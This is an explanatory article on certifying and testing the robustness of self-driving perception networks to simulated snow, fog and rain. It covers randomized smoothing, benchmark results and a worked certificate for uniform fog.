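# Certified safe regions for autonomous driving perception in snow, fog and rain

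## Driving perception, weather effects and certified regions

A certified safe region is a range of weather severity over which a mathematical proof guarantees that a perception model's output will not change. The perception model is the neural network that turns data from a self-driving car's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing laser pulses) into labels, boxes around objects or a steering angle. For example, a proof might guarantee that the network still outputs "pedestrian" for a particular street picture when snow of any strength up to 0.5 on a stated scale is added. In *GSmooth*, Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022) used snow to illustrate the idea and wanted users to know a model's safe regions. The subject combines two fields that developed separately. Sensor engineers measure how weather affects cameras and lidar, and computer scientists prove properties of neural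 networks, mostly to guard against deliberate attacks.

### What the model outputs, and what weather does to its input

Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021), in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, describe the tasks of perception. Object detection identifies objects and draws a rectangular box around each. Tracking estimates their heading and speed so that the car can predict where they will go. Planning and control software uses these results to set the steering, throttle and braking. Errors in perception therefore carry over into planning and control, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, argued that the lack of guarantees for perception hinders guarantees for the whole vehicle. Most proofs so far concern the simplest perception output, one label per image.

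Ordinary rain only slightly weakens a lidar beam passing through it. In work that Zhang and colleagues report, rain was very unlikely to reduce signal power by more than 10%. Water on the lidar's window reduces it more, by 25% to about 50% depending on the size of the drops. Very heavy rain can also form fog-like clumps that produce false obstacles. A single drop on a camera lens may spoil the image.

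Fog scatters lidar's laser light and adds a nearly uniform haze to camera images. In a Japanese weather chamber with visibility reduced to 17 m, lidar detected a human figure from no more than 13 m away, with very few points to recognise it by. At 162 m visibility, the distance was 47 m. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) reports a test on camera images from Waymo's driving dataset with simulated fog. In very heavy fog, recall (the share of the objects present that the model finds) was 0.076. Training a separate model for that fog density raised recall to 0.232, but the model still missed more than three-quarters of the objects.

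Falling snowflakes create stray lidar points and hide objects behind them, and snow kicked up by a car ahead can leave gaps in the lidar's view of the road. In camera images, flakes blur the edges of objects, and those that land on the lens melt to slush and may refreeze into an opaque patch. Snow on the ground covers lane lines and other road markings, even after the sky clears.

Zhang and colleagues rate these effects from 0 (negligible) to 5 (false detection or outright failure). A 3 means errors up to 30% of the time, and a 4 means errors 30% to 50% of the time.

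| Condition | Lidar | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rain (under 4 mm per hour) | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Heavy rain (over 25 mm per hour) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Fog (visibility under 0.5 km) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Snow | 5 | 2 falling, 3 lying | 2 |

Radar looks like the obvious way out, but *ObsDriveBench* (2026) notes the price: radar gives only coarse geometric information.

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found that five detectors located cars more accurately in frames with heavier snowfall, using real lidar recordings from Michigan and Canada. The flakes themselves did reduce accuracy, at least in the Michigan data, where filtering them out raised the score by 6.72% on average. But accuracy still rose with snowfall after filtering. Cars in the snowier frames had more laser points on them, and Yang and Bos suspect that snow lying on the bodywork enlarges the surface and makes it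 reflect more diffusely. Whatever the cause, a severity scale that counts only flakes in the air can rank an easier scene as the harder one.

### The certified property

A proof needs the weather in mathematical form. A weather transformation τ takes a clear image x and a severity θ and returns the same scene in bad weather:

x' = τ(θ, x)

The severity may be one number, such as the density of fog, or several, such as the size, number and direction of snowflakes. With f for the perception model, the certified property is

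f(τ(θ, x)) = f(x) for every θ with ‖θ‖ ≤ R

where ‖θ‖ is the overall size of θ (for a single number, simply its absolute value) and R is the limit up to which the proof holds. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, write the same condition for image changes that include rain and fog. Kouvaros and Lomuscio call their version, for shifts, scalings and changes of brightness, a local property, because it concerns one image. A proof for one frame of a drive carries no guarantee for the next.

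Much of the older work on certificates limits how far pixel values may move, whatever the cause, which suits weather poorly. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, point out that changes such as rotation or altered contrast move the pixels a long way, although the content stays recognisable and only a few parameters govern the change. In an example from Kouvaros and Lomuscio, a brightened copy of a handwritten digit lay 17.16 from the original by the usual pixel distance, and a copy with random noise lay 16.02 away. Any limit wide enough to admit the harmless brightening would also admit the noise, for which it is much less clear that the label should stay the same. Limiting the severity of the change instead of the pixel distance avoids this problem.

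Suppose now that the severity is a single number from 0 to 1, and that a network looking for a car behaves like this:

`0: car —— 0.3: car —— 0.5: car —— 0.8: no car —— 1.0: car`

Engineers who test at severities 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 see three passes and miss the failure at 0.8. If they add a test at 0.8 and repair the network there, it may still fail at 0.77. The range is continuous, so no grid of tests can cover every value, as Li and colleagues remark in *TSS*. Where θ has several components, the model can also fail on some images at a given severity but not others. In the snow illustration of Hao and colleagues, the model is certified at 0.3 and 0.5, but at 1.0 it may err on one snowy image even if it handles others of equal severity.

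Tests are still useful. In *SoK*, a systematic survey of certification methods, Li, Xie and Li (2020) describe attacks and proofs as approaching a model's robustness from two sides. Attacks look for inputs that break the model and tend to overestimate its robustness, since a search may miss the worst case, while proofs tend to underestimate it. On the scale above, the failure at 0.8 rules out any valid certificate that reaches 0.8. A proof up to 0.5 would certify that range, and the range between 0.5 and 0.8 would stay uncertain until somebody found a failure at a lower value or a proof that extended further.

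### Certified radius and certified accuracy

The certified region of an image is the set of severities that the proof covers, and the certified radius is the size of that region, measured from the unaltered image. To describe a model over a whole test set, researchers use certified accuracy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define it at a radius r as the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. Five invented images show how the count works:

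| Image | Label on the clear image | Certified radius | Counts at 0.3 | Counts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | correct | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Pedestrian | correct | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| Stop sign | correct | 0.35 | yes | no |
| Truck | correct | 0.1 | no | no |
| Cyclist | wrong ("pole") | 0.9 | no | no |

Ordinary accuracy here is 80% (four in five). Certified accuracy is 60% at severity 0.3, 40% at 0.5 and zero at 0.8. Just above 0.5, the proof no longer covers the pedestrian, though the network may still classify it correctly.

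### Unchanged, correct, safe

The cyclist has the largest radius in the table but the wrong label. This can happen because the certified property compares the network's output in snow with its output on the clear image, not with the true label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the general point that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that changes the class, but the class itself may be wrong. Their extreme case is a classifier that gives the same answer to every image, which is certified everywhere but useless. They worry about attackers who exploit the confusion between certified and correct predictions, but the same problem arises when weather is the only adversary. Certified accuracy addresses it on a test set, where the true labels are available. On the road there are no true labels, so the car would have a radius but no way to check whether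 the prediction is correct.

A correct output can still come too late. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a paper from the US standards institute NIST, work through a car that has to halt at a stop sign. Its stopping distance in metres is the distance covered during the reaction time plus the braking distance:

s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

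Here s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road, not the perception model. At 30 miles per hour with a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance is 25.84 m on dry asphalt and 50.72 m on wet. A network that recognises the sign at 40 m in both conditions satisfies the certified property, but on the wet road the car stops more than 10 m past the sign. Dense fog is worse, because at the same speed the car covers about 13.4 m before the brakes act, slightly more than the 13 m at which lidar first detected the human figure in the weather chamber.

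Engineers handle such limits for the whole vehicle through its operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, including weather, in which a driving system is designed to operate. A certified region for the perception model could provide evidence for the weather part of that domain, but the domain also covers road grip, speed and braking.

### Sound, complete and probabilistic certificates

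A certification method is sound if it never certifies a range that contains a failure, and complete if it never refuses a range that is free of failures. If the network first fails at a severity of exactly 0.8, a sound but incomplete method might certify only up to 0.5, while a method that is both sound and complete can certify any limit below 0.8. A method that certified up to 0.9 would be unsound. Kouvaros and Lomuscio instead describe completeness as a guarantee that the method will find any misclassification that exists.

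One way to certify a label is to subtract a rival label's score from the network's score for that label, then find the smallest value of this margin over all permitted images. If the smallest margin is positive against every rival, the label cannot change. Finding the exact minimum is an NP-complete problem, as Li and colleagues explain in *SoK*, so the computation required can increase sharply as networks grow. Most methods therefore compute a lower bound on the margin, which is quicker but often loose. This makes them incomplete. When such a method fails to certify an image in fog, either the network really fails somewhere in the permitted range or the bound was too loose, and the result alone doesn't show which.

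A deterministic certificate holds with certainty for every image that the transformation describes, while a probabilistic certificate rests on random samples and carries a small, chosen risk of error, often 0.1%. This is the risk that a bad draw of samples yields a certificate for a range in which the output does change, not the chance that the car misreads a snowy street. Among a thousand certificates issued at 0.1%, one may be wrong on average. Probabilistic certificates have the great advantage of working with networks of almost any size, but Yuan and colleagues consider them less desirable where security is critical.

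### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is the main source of probabilistic certificates. Cohen and colleagues developed it for random pixel noise; the version for image transformations randomizes the severity of the transformation instead. It runs the network on many altered copies of one image, each with a severity drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, then averages the outputs and chooses the class with the highest average. The network and the averaging together are called a smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to this classifier, not to the network alone.

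From the samples one computes a cautious lower bound for the probability of the leading class and a cautious upper bound for that of the runner-up. The certified radius follows:

R = (σ/2)(Ψ(pA) − Ψ(pB))

The radius R is the severity up to which the answer cannot change. σ is the standard deviation of the random severities, and pA and pB are the bounds for the leading class and the runner-up. Ψ, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Ψ(0.5) is 0 and Ψ(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is about 0.64. If the bounds are closer, at 0.6 and 0.4, R shrinks to about 0.13.

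The formula is easiest to understand with two classes. Suppose the image already contains snow of severity ξ. If severities add, the random draws form the same bell curve, shifted by ξ. For a small shift the old and new curves largely overlap, so the average output cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues calculated the largest possible change across all networks that match the observed probabilities. The worst network has a straight boundary between the classes, at right angles to the shift. Even for this network, the leading class keeps more than half the probability as long as ξ is below σΨ(pA). The general formula gives the same value when pB = 1 − pA. Because the argument covers every network, the method does not require analysing the layers of the one in use.

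Smoothing adds computing time and reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues used 100 samples to guess the leading class and 100,000 to bound its probability. If the bound did not exceed one half, the procedure abstained. Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware, while a prediction alone, from 100 samples, took 0.15 seconds. At that speed, certification is practical only for recorded images in the laboratory. A smoothed classifier with 67% ordinary accuracy on ImageNet had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. The best certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%. These radii measure pixel noise, so they can't be read as amounts of snow. A larger σ permits larger radii but obscures the image details the network uses to classify.

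The phrase "if severities simply add up" adds a further condition for weather. Hao and colleagues state the formula for transformations that are additive, meaning that τ(θ, τ(ξ, x)) = τ(θ + ξ, x), or for which the order of two applications makes no difference. Image shifts and Gaussian blur both qualify. They are resolvable transformations, meaning that two applications always equal a single one with some other parameter. Snow rendered on top of an already snowy image may not look like any single snowfall the same program can produce, and the argument fails at its first step for such a transformation.

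## Tests in simulated snow and fog, and what they leave unproved

Most of what researchers know about driving models in bad weather comes from tests. To test a perception model, they apply a weather transformation to labelled street images at a few severities, run the model on the results and count the mistakes. The model's accuracy on this finite set of altered images is its empirical robustness. A test needs only one run of the network per image, and it works with any snow that a program can draw, whether or not applying two snow transformations in a row is equivalent to applying a third.

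### Detection scores in simulated weather

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early benchmark of this kind for object detectors. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels, to three public image collections. The corruptions include snow, frost and fog, as well as blur, noise and digital faults. Detectors may not be trained on any of the 15, because the benchmark is meant to measure performance on corruptions absent from the training data.

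The score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of objects the detector finds with the share of its boxes that are right. Faster R-CNN, then a standard detector, scored 36.4 on clear street scenes from the Cityscapes collection and 12.2, a third of that, when averaged over all corruptions and severity levels. On the simpler photographs of another collection, PASCAL VOC, it kept about 60% of its score. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects.

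The 12.2 includes blur and noise, so it is not specific to snow. A version of Cityscapes with carefully simulated fog at three densities gives a cleaner result for fog. The last column of the table shows a detector that also trained on copies of the images repainted with the textures of artworks, which makes a network rely less on surface texture. Its training images contained no fog either.

| Fog density (attenuation per metre) | Distance at which a light beam falls to 5% | Score, standard training | Score, repainted copies added |
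|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | – | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| 0.005 | about 600 m | 30.2 | 32.2 |
| 0.01 | about 300 m | 25.1 | 29.9 |
| 0.02 | about 150 m | 18.7 | 26.2 |

Real weather lowered the detector's scores much less than simulated weather did. Michaelis and colleagues trained the detector on clear-weather frames from BDD100K, a large set of driving videos, and tested it on 725 real images each of clear, rainy and snowy conditions. It scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. They warn that the weather in these images is often mild, and that many "rainy" ones show only a wet road. Adding the repainted copies raised the score by 0.6 points in real snow, compared with 7.5 in the densest simulated fog. They could not give a result for real fog because the test part of the collection held only 13 foggy images.

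A more recent test found a far steeper drop. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, added simulated weather to nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and ran two detectors that estimate three-dimensional boxes using only camera images. Snow cut the first detector's score from 29.8 to 2.07 and the second's from 31.7 to 3.45. In rain and fog, both scored about 17 or 18. The strength of the weather was chosen at random from five levels, so the snow scores combine light and heavy snow and don't show at which level the detectors failed.

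The 15% loss in real snow is hard to reconcile with the loss of about 90% in simulated snow, though the two cannot be compared directly because the detectors, images and scoring all differ. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that the real photographs show mild winter conditions, that the program simulates harsher snow than most drivers ever see, or both. In the lidar recordings of Yang and Bos, accuracy rose with snowfall, which is another reason to think that a score in simulated snow may predict little about performance on a real winter road.

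### Fifty versions of one street image

Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, tested robustness on single images, whereas a benchmark score describes a model over a whole collection. They took pictures from a driving simulator and made 50 variants of each, half with heavy rain and half with fog, varying the strength at random. Three networks predicted a steering angle for every variant. A prediction counted as correct if it was close enough to the recorded angle, with a tolerance that depended on the network's own average error on unaltered images. An image was classed as weak if the network got fewer than 75% of its variants right.

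Of the images that a network called Epoch handled correctly in clear weather, 45.8% were weak, and a test on the clear images would have passed all of them.

Among images that Zhong and colleagues drew at random as a baseline, 59% were weak for Epoch, 24% for NVIDIA's DAVE-2 and 18% even for the best network, Chauffeur. These shares include images that the networks already got wrong in clear weather. Because Epoch did worst and all three networks are old designs, the 45.8% is not an estimate for steering networks in general.

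Zhong and colleagues compare an overall robustness score to an estimate of how buggy a program is, which doesn't locate the bugs. To find weak images, they trained a second network to recognise them from the features that the steering network computes internally. It flagged 5,466 images for the Epoch steering network, 1,112 of them wrongly, and 1,102 for Chauffeur, about half of them wrongly. A detector like this could warn a driver in real time that the steering network may be unreliable in the current scene, which a benchmark average can't do. But its warnings are predictions, so the absence of a warning doesn't guarantee that the network is robust in that scene.

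### A search for fog that turns the steering

Random variants mostly turn up common failures. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, went looking for harmful fog directly. They trained a generator, a network that produces images, on sunny road scenes and on real photographs of fog around Zurich, until it could turn a sunny scene into a foggy one. To the usual training objective, which rewards realistic fog, they added a second term:

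θ − |N(φ(x)) − N(x)|

Here x is the sunny image, φ(x) is its foggy version, and N(x) is the steering angle that the network under test predicts. θ is the target deviation, 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees. Training minimizes the whole objective, and this term shrinks as the fog moves the predicted steering angle further from its clear-weather value. The generator therefore learns to produce fog that looks plausible and misleads the network. The weights were 0.8 for realism and 0.2 for deviation. A deviation weight of 0.5 badly degraded the image quality.

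Compared with fog from the same kind of generator without the extra term, the optimised fog changed the predicted angle by an average of 1.09 radians (62 degrees) for AutoPilot, an open-source network based on an NVIDIA design, and 0.76 radians (44 degrees) for a network from Comma AI. The changes varied widely around both averages.

Some of the steering error may come from artefacts of the image generator that no weather would produce, so it is unclear how much is due to fog. Only ten people judged the realism of the images, and about 48% found the optimised fog real enough. The experiment does show that two foggy versions of one scene, neither of which looks absurd, can lead to very different steering.

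Retraining on the optimised fog reduced AutoPilot's deviation from 1.81 radians to 0.17. The retrained network may still be vulnerable to other fog, because the fog in the second test came from a generator trained to mislead the original network. Machiraju and Balasubramanian do not report a new search for fog that misleads the retrained one.

### Traffic signs in heavier snow than in training

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, includes a method from 2020 that builds such a search into training. One of its test collections is CURE-TSR, which contains pictures of traffic signs under snow and other disturbances at graded levels. As in the fog study, a generator G first learns how the weather changes an image. The classifier then trains on this problem:

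minimise over w the average of max over δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w)

The classifier's weights are w, the correct label is y, and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The generator setting δ determines what the added snow looks like. For each training image, the inner step searches for the snow that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss.

The inner step is too hard to solve exactly, so Robey offers three shortcuts. One draws k settings at random and keeps the worst. Another starts from one setting and moves it step by step in the direction that raises the loss. The third skips the search and trains on k random settings.

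Robey trained classifiers on images with low levels of conditions such as snow and tested them on higher levels. In the best case, these classifiers beat competing ones by 15 percentage points. The competitors had either ordinary training or training against small changes in pixel values, and Robey acknowledges that neither approach was designed for weather. The result is still useful for driving, because a car will eventually encounter heavier snow than its training images contained.

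The worst of k random settings is seldom the worst of all settings, and a step-by-step search can stop at a local peak. These shortcuts are good enough for training, but the accuracy figures they produce are not a certificate.

### Where a good score can mislead

The 2019 benchmark's average of 12.2 combines 75 scores, from 15 corruptions at five levels each. A developer could raise it by improving the detector on blurred images, even if the detector still missed pedestrians in heavy snow. Publishing the snow scores separately would help, but each one is also an average over thousands of objects of different sizes and at different distances. In the steering study, the single accuracy figure for clear images likewise did not show that nearly half of the successes were fragile.

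Any grid of tests also leaves the conditions between its levels untested. Foggy Cityscapes, for example, has only three fog densities. The average score declines steadily across them, but a detector that finds a particular cyclist at 0.01 and 0.02 may still miss him at 0.015.

Snow is harder to test than uniform fog because a severity level may fix the number and size of the flakes but not where each one appears in the image. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of the flake patterns possible at level 3, a benchmark with one random pattern per image has a 1% chance of exposing the fault. Testing fifty patterns would raise that chance to only about 40%.

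Michaelis and colleagues keep their benchmark's corruptions out of training because, in earlier experiments, training on one kind of corruption did not improve accuracy on other kinds. A network can also do well on random snow but fail when somebody searches for parameters that cause errors, which is how Hao and colleagues attacked classifiers in the GSmooth work. The steep improvement after retraining on misleading fog was tested only against the attack used in training, so it may not hold against others.

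The tests are still valid. If the altered image is realistic, a failure shows a real fault in the model, but people infer too much from a pass.

### The arithmetic of zero failures

Statistics can turn a pass into a bound. Let p be the unknown probability that the model fails on a randomly chosen trial, for example one street image with one random snowfall. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit for p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

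(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p for small p, gives

p ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. A larger p would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such test runs.

| Trials, all without failure | Upper limit for the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 25 (the fog variants of one image in the steering study) | 11% |
| 725 (the real snowy images in the 2019 study) | 1 in 240 |
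| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The first two rows are hypothetical, since no detector came near a perfect result on the snowy images, but they show how little even a perfect result would have established. A steering network that handles all 25 foggy variants of an image could still fail on a tenth of the fog settings they came from. A single failure increases the number of trials needed, to about 4.7 million to support a failure rate of 1 in a million.

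One camera recording 20 frames per second collects three million frames in 42 hours, but these are not three million independent trials. Consecutive frames show almost the same cars at almost the same distances, under the same sky and through the same drop of water on the lens. If the detector finds the van ahead in one frame, it will very probably find it in the next, so the second success adds hardly any information.

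The nuScenes collection has about 40,000 labelled frames from 1,000 drives of some 20 seconds each. If every frame were an independent trial, a run through the whole collection without a failure would put the failure rate below 1 in 13,000. If the frames of each drive either all passed or all failed, there would be only 1,000 trials, and the limit would be 1 in 333. The actual limit lies between these two, depending on how strongly failures cluster. Even separate drives are not fully independent if they took place in the same snowstorm.

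The limit on the failure rate holds only if the model stays fixed. If engineers repair the model after a failure and repeat the test on the same images, the second run is no longer a fair sample, because they have fitted the model to the test. The limit also applies only to the mix of weather in the trials. A test that picks one of five snow levels with equal probability bounds the failure rate for that mix, but real snowfall is not spread evenly across the levels.

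The same reasoning applies to whole vehicles. Li and colleagues quote an average of 210,000 km between accidents for Waymo, the robotaxi operator. To show with 95% confidence that its accident rate in snow is no higher than this, the company would have to drive 630,000 km in snow without an accident, or about a million kilometres with one accident. Strictly speaking, it would have to restart the count for each new version of the software.

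Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but its certificate covers every severity within the radius. For an ordinary network, which lacks smoothing's averaging, 3,000 successful samples do not rule out failures on up to one severity in a thousand.

### The reply: weather does not aim

People who rely on tests have a good answer to much of this. An attacker searches for a model's weak points and will find a flake pattern that occurs once in a trillion snowfalls, but natural snow does not target those weak points. Passengers' safety depends on how often the car fails on real roads, and a failure that never occurs there harms nobody. If a proof covers only light snow because of one extremely rare arrangement of flakes, they argue, it may keep cars off the road without making anyone safer. The same objection applies to the misleading fog, which half of its few judges did not find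 realistic enough.

Road tests also expose the system to slush on the lens, snow kicked up by the car ahead and buried lane lines, which all occur in ordinary winter driving, without anyone having to write a formula for them first. No proof can match this at present, because a certificate covers only the weather transformation in its premises and doesn't account for slush if the formula leaves it out.

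Not every perception error leads to a crash. In an example from Li and colleagues, a car misses a vehicle in the lane to its left, or mistakes it for a pedestrian, but its planned route stays the same. A tracker can also make up for a missed detection in a single frame. So a count of detection errors may make a system look more dangerous than it is.

These are good arguments for testing, but they do not settle the matter. Even random simulated snow can badly degrade a detector. In the nuScenes experiment, it lowered the first detector's score to 2.07, while three deliberate attacks on the pixels left scores between 2.59 and 8.30. Rare failures also add up. A failure in one frame out of a million would occur about every 14 hours on a single camera at 20 frames per second, and about every 50 seconds somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 cars driving through the same storm. If such failures are isolated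 frames, tracking will probably absorb them. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, which weakens the statistics and can also make failures come in runs, and the car may then lose sight of a pedestrian for a second or more.

How much the worst case matters depends on the kind of weather. A car that drives into a fog bank passes through every density between clear air and the thickest part. If its network fails in a narrow band of densities, the car will meet that band on every such trip, though perhaps for only a few frames. If fog is simulated with a single density parameter, a proof over the whole range therefore covers conditions that the car meets one after another. Snowflakes, however, can form far more patterns than will ever fall, so the worst pattern may never occur. For snow, the failure rate is often the more useful measure, as long as the simulated snow resembles real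 snow.

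## Fog with an explicit formula: smoothing and formal verification

Fog is the best candidate for a proof over a continuous range of weather, because a single density parameter can describe it. The easiest approach would be to reuse the pixel-noise certificates that randomized smoothing already provides, but these shrink on foggy images, in some cases to almost nothing.

### Pixel-noise certificates on foggy images

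In *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* (2022), Sun, Mehra and colleagues tested smoothed classifiers with pixel-noise certificates on images with 15 kinds of simulated corruption at five levels. They averaged the certified radius, measured in pixel distance, across images, counting it as zero when the classifier chose the wrong label. Such a radius guarantees that the classifier's answer for one particular foggy image will not change under small pixel changes, but it gives no guarantee for thicker or thinner fog.

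The table shows some of the averages that Sun and colleagues report for the standard training recipe, which adds pixel noise to the training images. CIFAR-10 contains photographs 32 pixels wide, in ten classes. The noise was stronger for ImageNet, so the columns are not directly comparable.

| Test images | Average radius, CIFAR-10 | Average radius, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.461 | 0.600 |
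| Random pixel noise | 0.448 | 0.342 |
| Snow | 0.394 | 0.148 |
| Frost | 0.347 | 0.170 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.013 |
| Altered contrast | 0.137 | 0.027 |

Fog reduced the classifier's average radius by 59% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on ImageNet. Snow reduced it less, whereas in the nuScenes experiment detectors performed far better in fog than in snow. Perhaps small, sharp snowflakes resemble the noise in the training images more than fog does.

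Sun and colleagues explain the weakness by splitting images into wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as the shift from bright sky to dark road, and high frequencies are edges and fine texture. In natural photographs, the low frequencies are much stronger. Random pixel noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it swamps the fine texture of a photograph but hardly affects the gradual changes. Training a network on noisy copies therefore exposes it mostly to fine disturbances and very little to gradual ones like fog, which smoothly brightens large areas and reduces their contrast.

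To check this, they added one wave pattern at a time to the test images, always at the same pixel strength. The average certified radius stayed below 0.3 for low- and middle-frequency patterns but was high for high-frequency ones. Other networks, trained for robustness but without certificates, still classified the corrupted images accurately, so the images were not simply too hard. Smoothing is not the only cause, because a deterministic method also certified fewer corrupted images. With that method, the share of CIFAR-10 images certified at a radius of 0.25 fell from 39.1% on unaltered images to 24.9% on the low-frequency group, which includes fog, snow and frost.

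FourierMix varies every frequency in the training images in proportion to its natural strength. Combined with a training term that rewards consistent predictions, it raised the average certified radius in fog from 0.187 to 0.275 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the radius rose from 0.013 to about 0.04, which is still close to zero.

### Randomizing the severity

Li and colleagues built *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing) on the version of smoothing that randomizes the severity of a change instead of the pixels.

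For blur, the proof has to compare two averages: one for the clear image with random blur ε, and one for an image that already has blur α, with random blur ε on top. The comparison becomes manageable if the transformation is resolvable, which *TSS* defines as

τ(β, τ(α, x)) = τ(γα(β), x)

for every image x and all parameters α and β. The resolving function γα converts the second parameter into the one that a single application would need. It must be one-to-one and differentiable, with a derivative that never vanishes. For an additive transformation such as blur, γα(β) is simply α + β.

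A simple haze that replaces a share of each pixel's colour with grey is resolvable but not additive. Two applications at 0.5 leave a quarter of the original colour, so they equal one application at 0.75, not 1.0.

For a resolvable transformation, both averages use the same clear image and differ only in the distribution of random severities. The certificate then depends on how much the two distributions overlap.

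Li and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images against several changes, with a 0.1% risk of error per certificate. They also attacked the smoothed classifiers and ordinary networks by searching the same parameter ranges for harmful values.

| Change | Certified accuracy | Smoothed classifier under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
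| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Rotation up to 30° either way | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |

The smoothed classifier's true worst-case accuracy lies between the first two columns. For blur and brightness, those columns differ by at most one percentage point, so the certified accuracy is close to the true value. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of unaltered images correctly but failed completely under combined changes in brightness and contrast.

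Rotation is not resolvable, because turning an image by 15° twice gives slightly different pixels from turning it by 30° once. Each turn interpolates between neighbouring pixels. Li and colleagues therefore sample many angles and compute a pixel-noise certificate at each. They then bound the pixel distance from any angle in the range to the nearest sampled one. If that distance is always smaller than the certified radius, the certificates together cover the whole range.

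In principle, this method works for any change in which pixel values vary continuously with the parameter, including any smooth fog formula. But it needs usable pixel-noise certificates around the foggy images, and on ImageNet their average radius was only 0.013. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image, that changes each colour value by less than a hundredth of one of its 256 brightness steps. The sampled fog densities would therefore have to be extremely close together, and each would need thousands of network runs.

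*TSS* does not certify robustness to fog or snow. It only tests them, among about 20 corruptions at the highest severity. A model trained against blur, shifts and changes in brightness and contrast classified 21.9% of the corrupted ImageNet images correctly, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary network and 25.7% for AugMix, a training method without certificates.

Neither blur nor fog can be negative, but a bell curve centred on zero would produce negative values half the time. Negative fog would increase the contrast of distant objects until their pixel values left the permitted range. For blur, Li and colleagues tried three distributions with no negative values: uniform, a folded bell curve, and exponential, in which small values are common and large ones increasingly rare. The exponential distribution gave the largest average radius on all three of their image collections.

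### A worked certificate for uniform fog

The exponential version of the method fits a standard fog formula. The illustrative calculation below uses invented probabilities, not measurements from a real network.

For each pixel, let x be its brightness in the clear image and d the distance in metres to whatever it shows. A is the airlight, the brightness of the fog itself. The foggy pixel is

x' = exp(−βd)·x + (1 − exp(−βd))·A

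The severity β is the attenuation per metre, which also defines the three fog levels of Foggy Cityscapes. The factor exp(−βd) is the fraction of an object's light that gets through the fog, so the object's colours fade into the fog as its distance d increases.

Now add fog of density β₂ to an image that already has fog of density β₁:

exp(−β₂d)·[exp(−β₁d)·x + (1 − exp(−β₁d))·A] + (1 − exp(−β₂d))·A

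On multiplying out, the term exp(−β₂d)·A appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

exp(−(β₁ + β₂)d)·x + (1 − exp(−(β₁ + β₂)d))·A

which is the original formula with density β₁ + β₂. For a dark pixel of brightness 0.2 at a distance of 50 m, with airlight 0.8, fog of 0.01 per metre raises the brightness to 0.436. A second dose raises it to 0.579, and so does a single dose of 0.02. Because the sum β₁ + β₂ does not involve d, the rule holds for all pixels at once, whatever their distances. Uniform fog is therefore additive.

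The smoothed classifier adds random fog with the probability density λ·exp(−λz) for z ≥ 0, where λ is the rate and 1/λ the mean. If the image already contains fog α, the total is never less than α. Above α, the total has the density

λ·exp(−λ(z − α)) = exp(λα) · λ·exp(−λz)

which is the density for the clear image times a constant. The existing fog thus eliminates all outcomes below α, whose probability was 1 − exp(−λα), and scales up the others equally.

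As before, pA and pB are the bounds for the leading class and the runner-up on the clear image. In the worst case, the leading class won every outcome that has disappeared and the runner-up won none of them. Before scaling, the leading class then has pA − (1 − exp(−λα)) left, while the runner-up still has pB. The scaling factor is the same for both, so the leading class stays ahead as long as

pA − 1 + exp(−λα) > pB

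Solving for α gives the certified radius

R = −ln(1 − pA + pB)/λ

and this is the formula that Li and colleagues prove for exponential noise.

For a mean density of 0.01 per metre (λ = 100), with pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R = −ln(0.2)/100, or about 0.0161 per metre. The equivalent visibility is the meteorological optical range, the distance over which a light beam falls to 5% of its strength. Setting exp(−βd) = 0.05 gives d = 2.996/β, which is about 186 m when β = R. The certificate therefore covers all uniform fog from clear air down to a visibility of 186 m.

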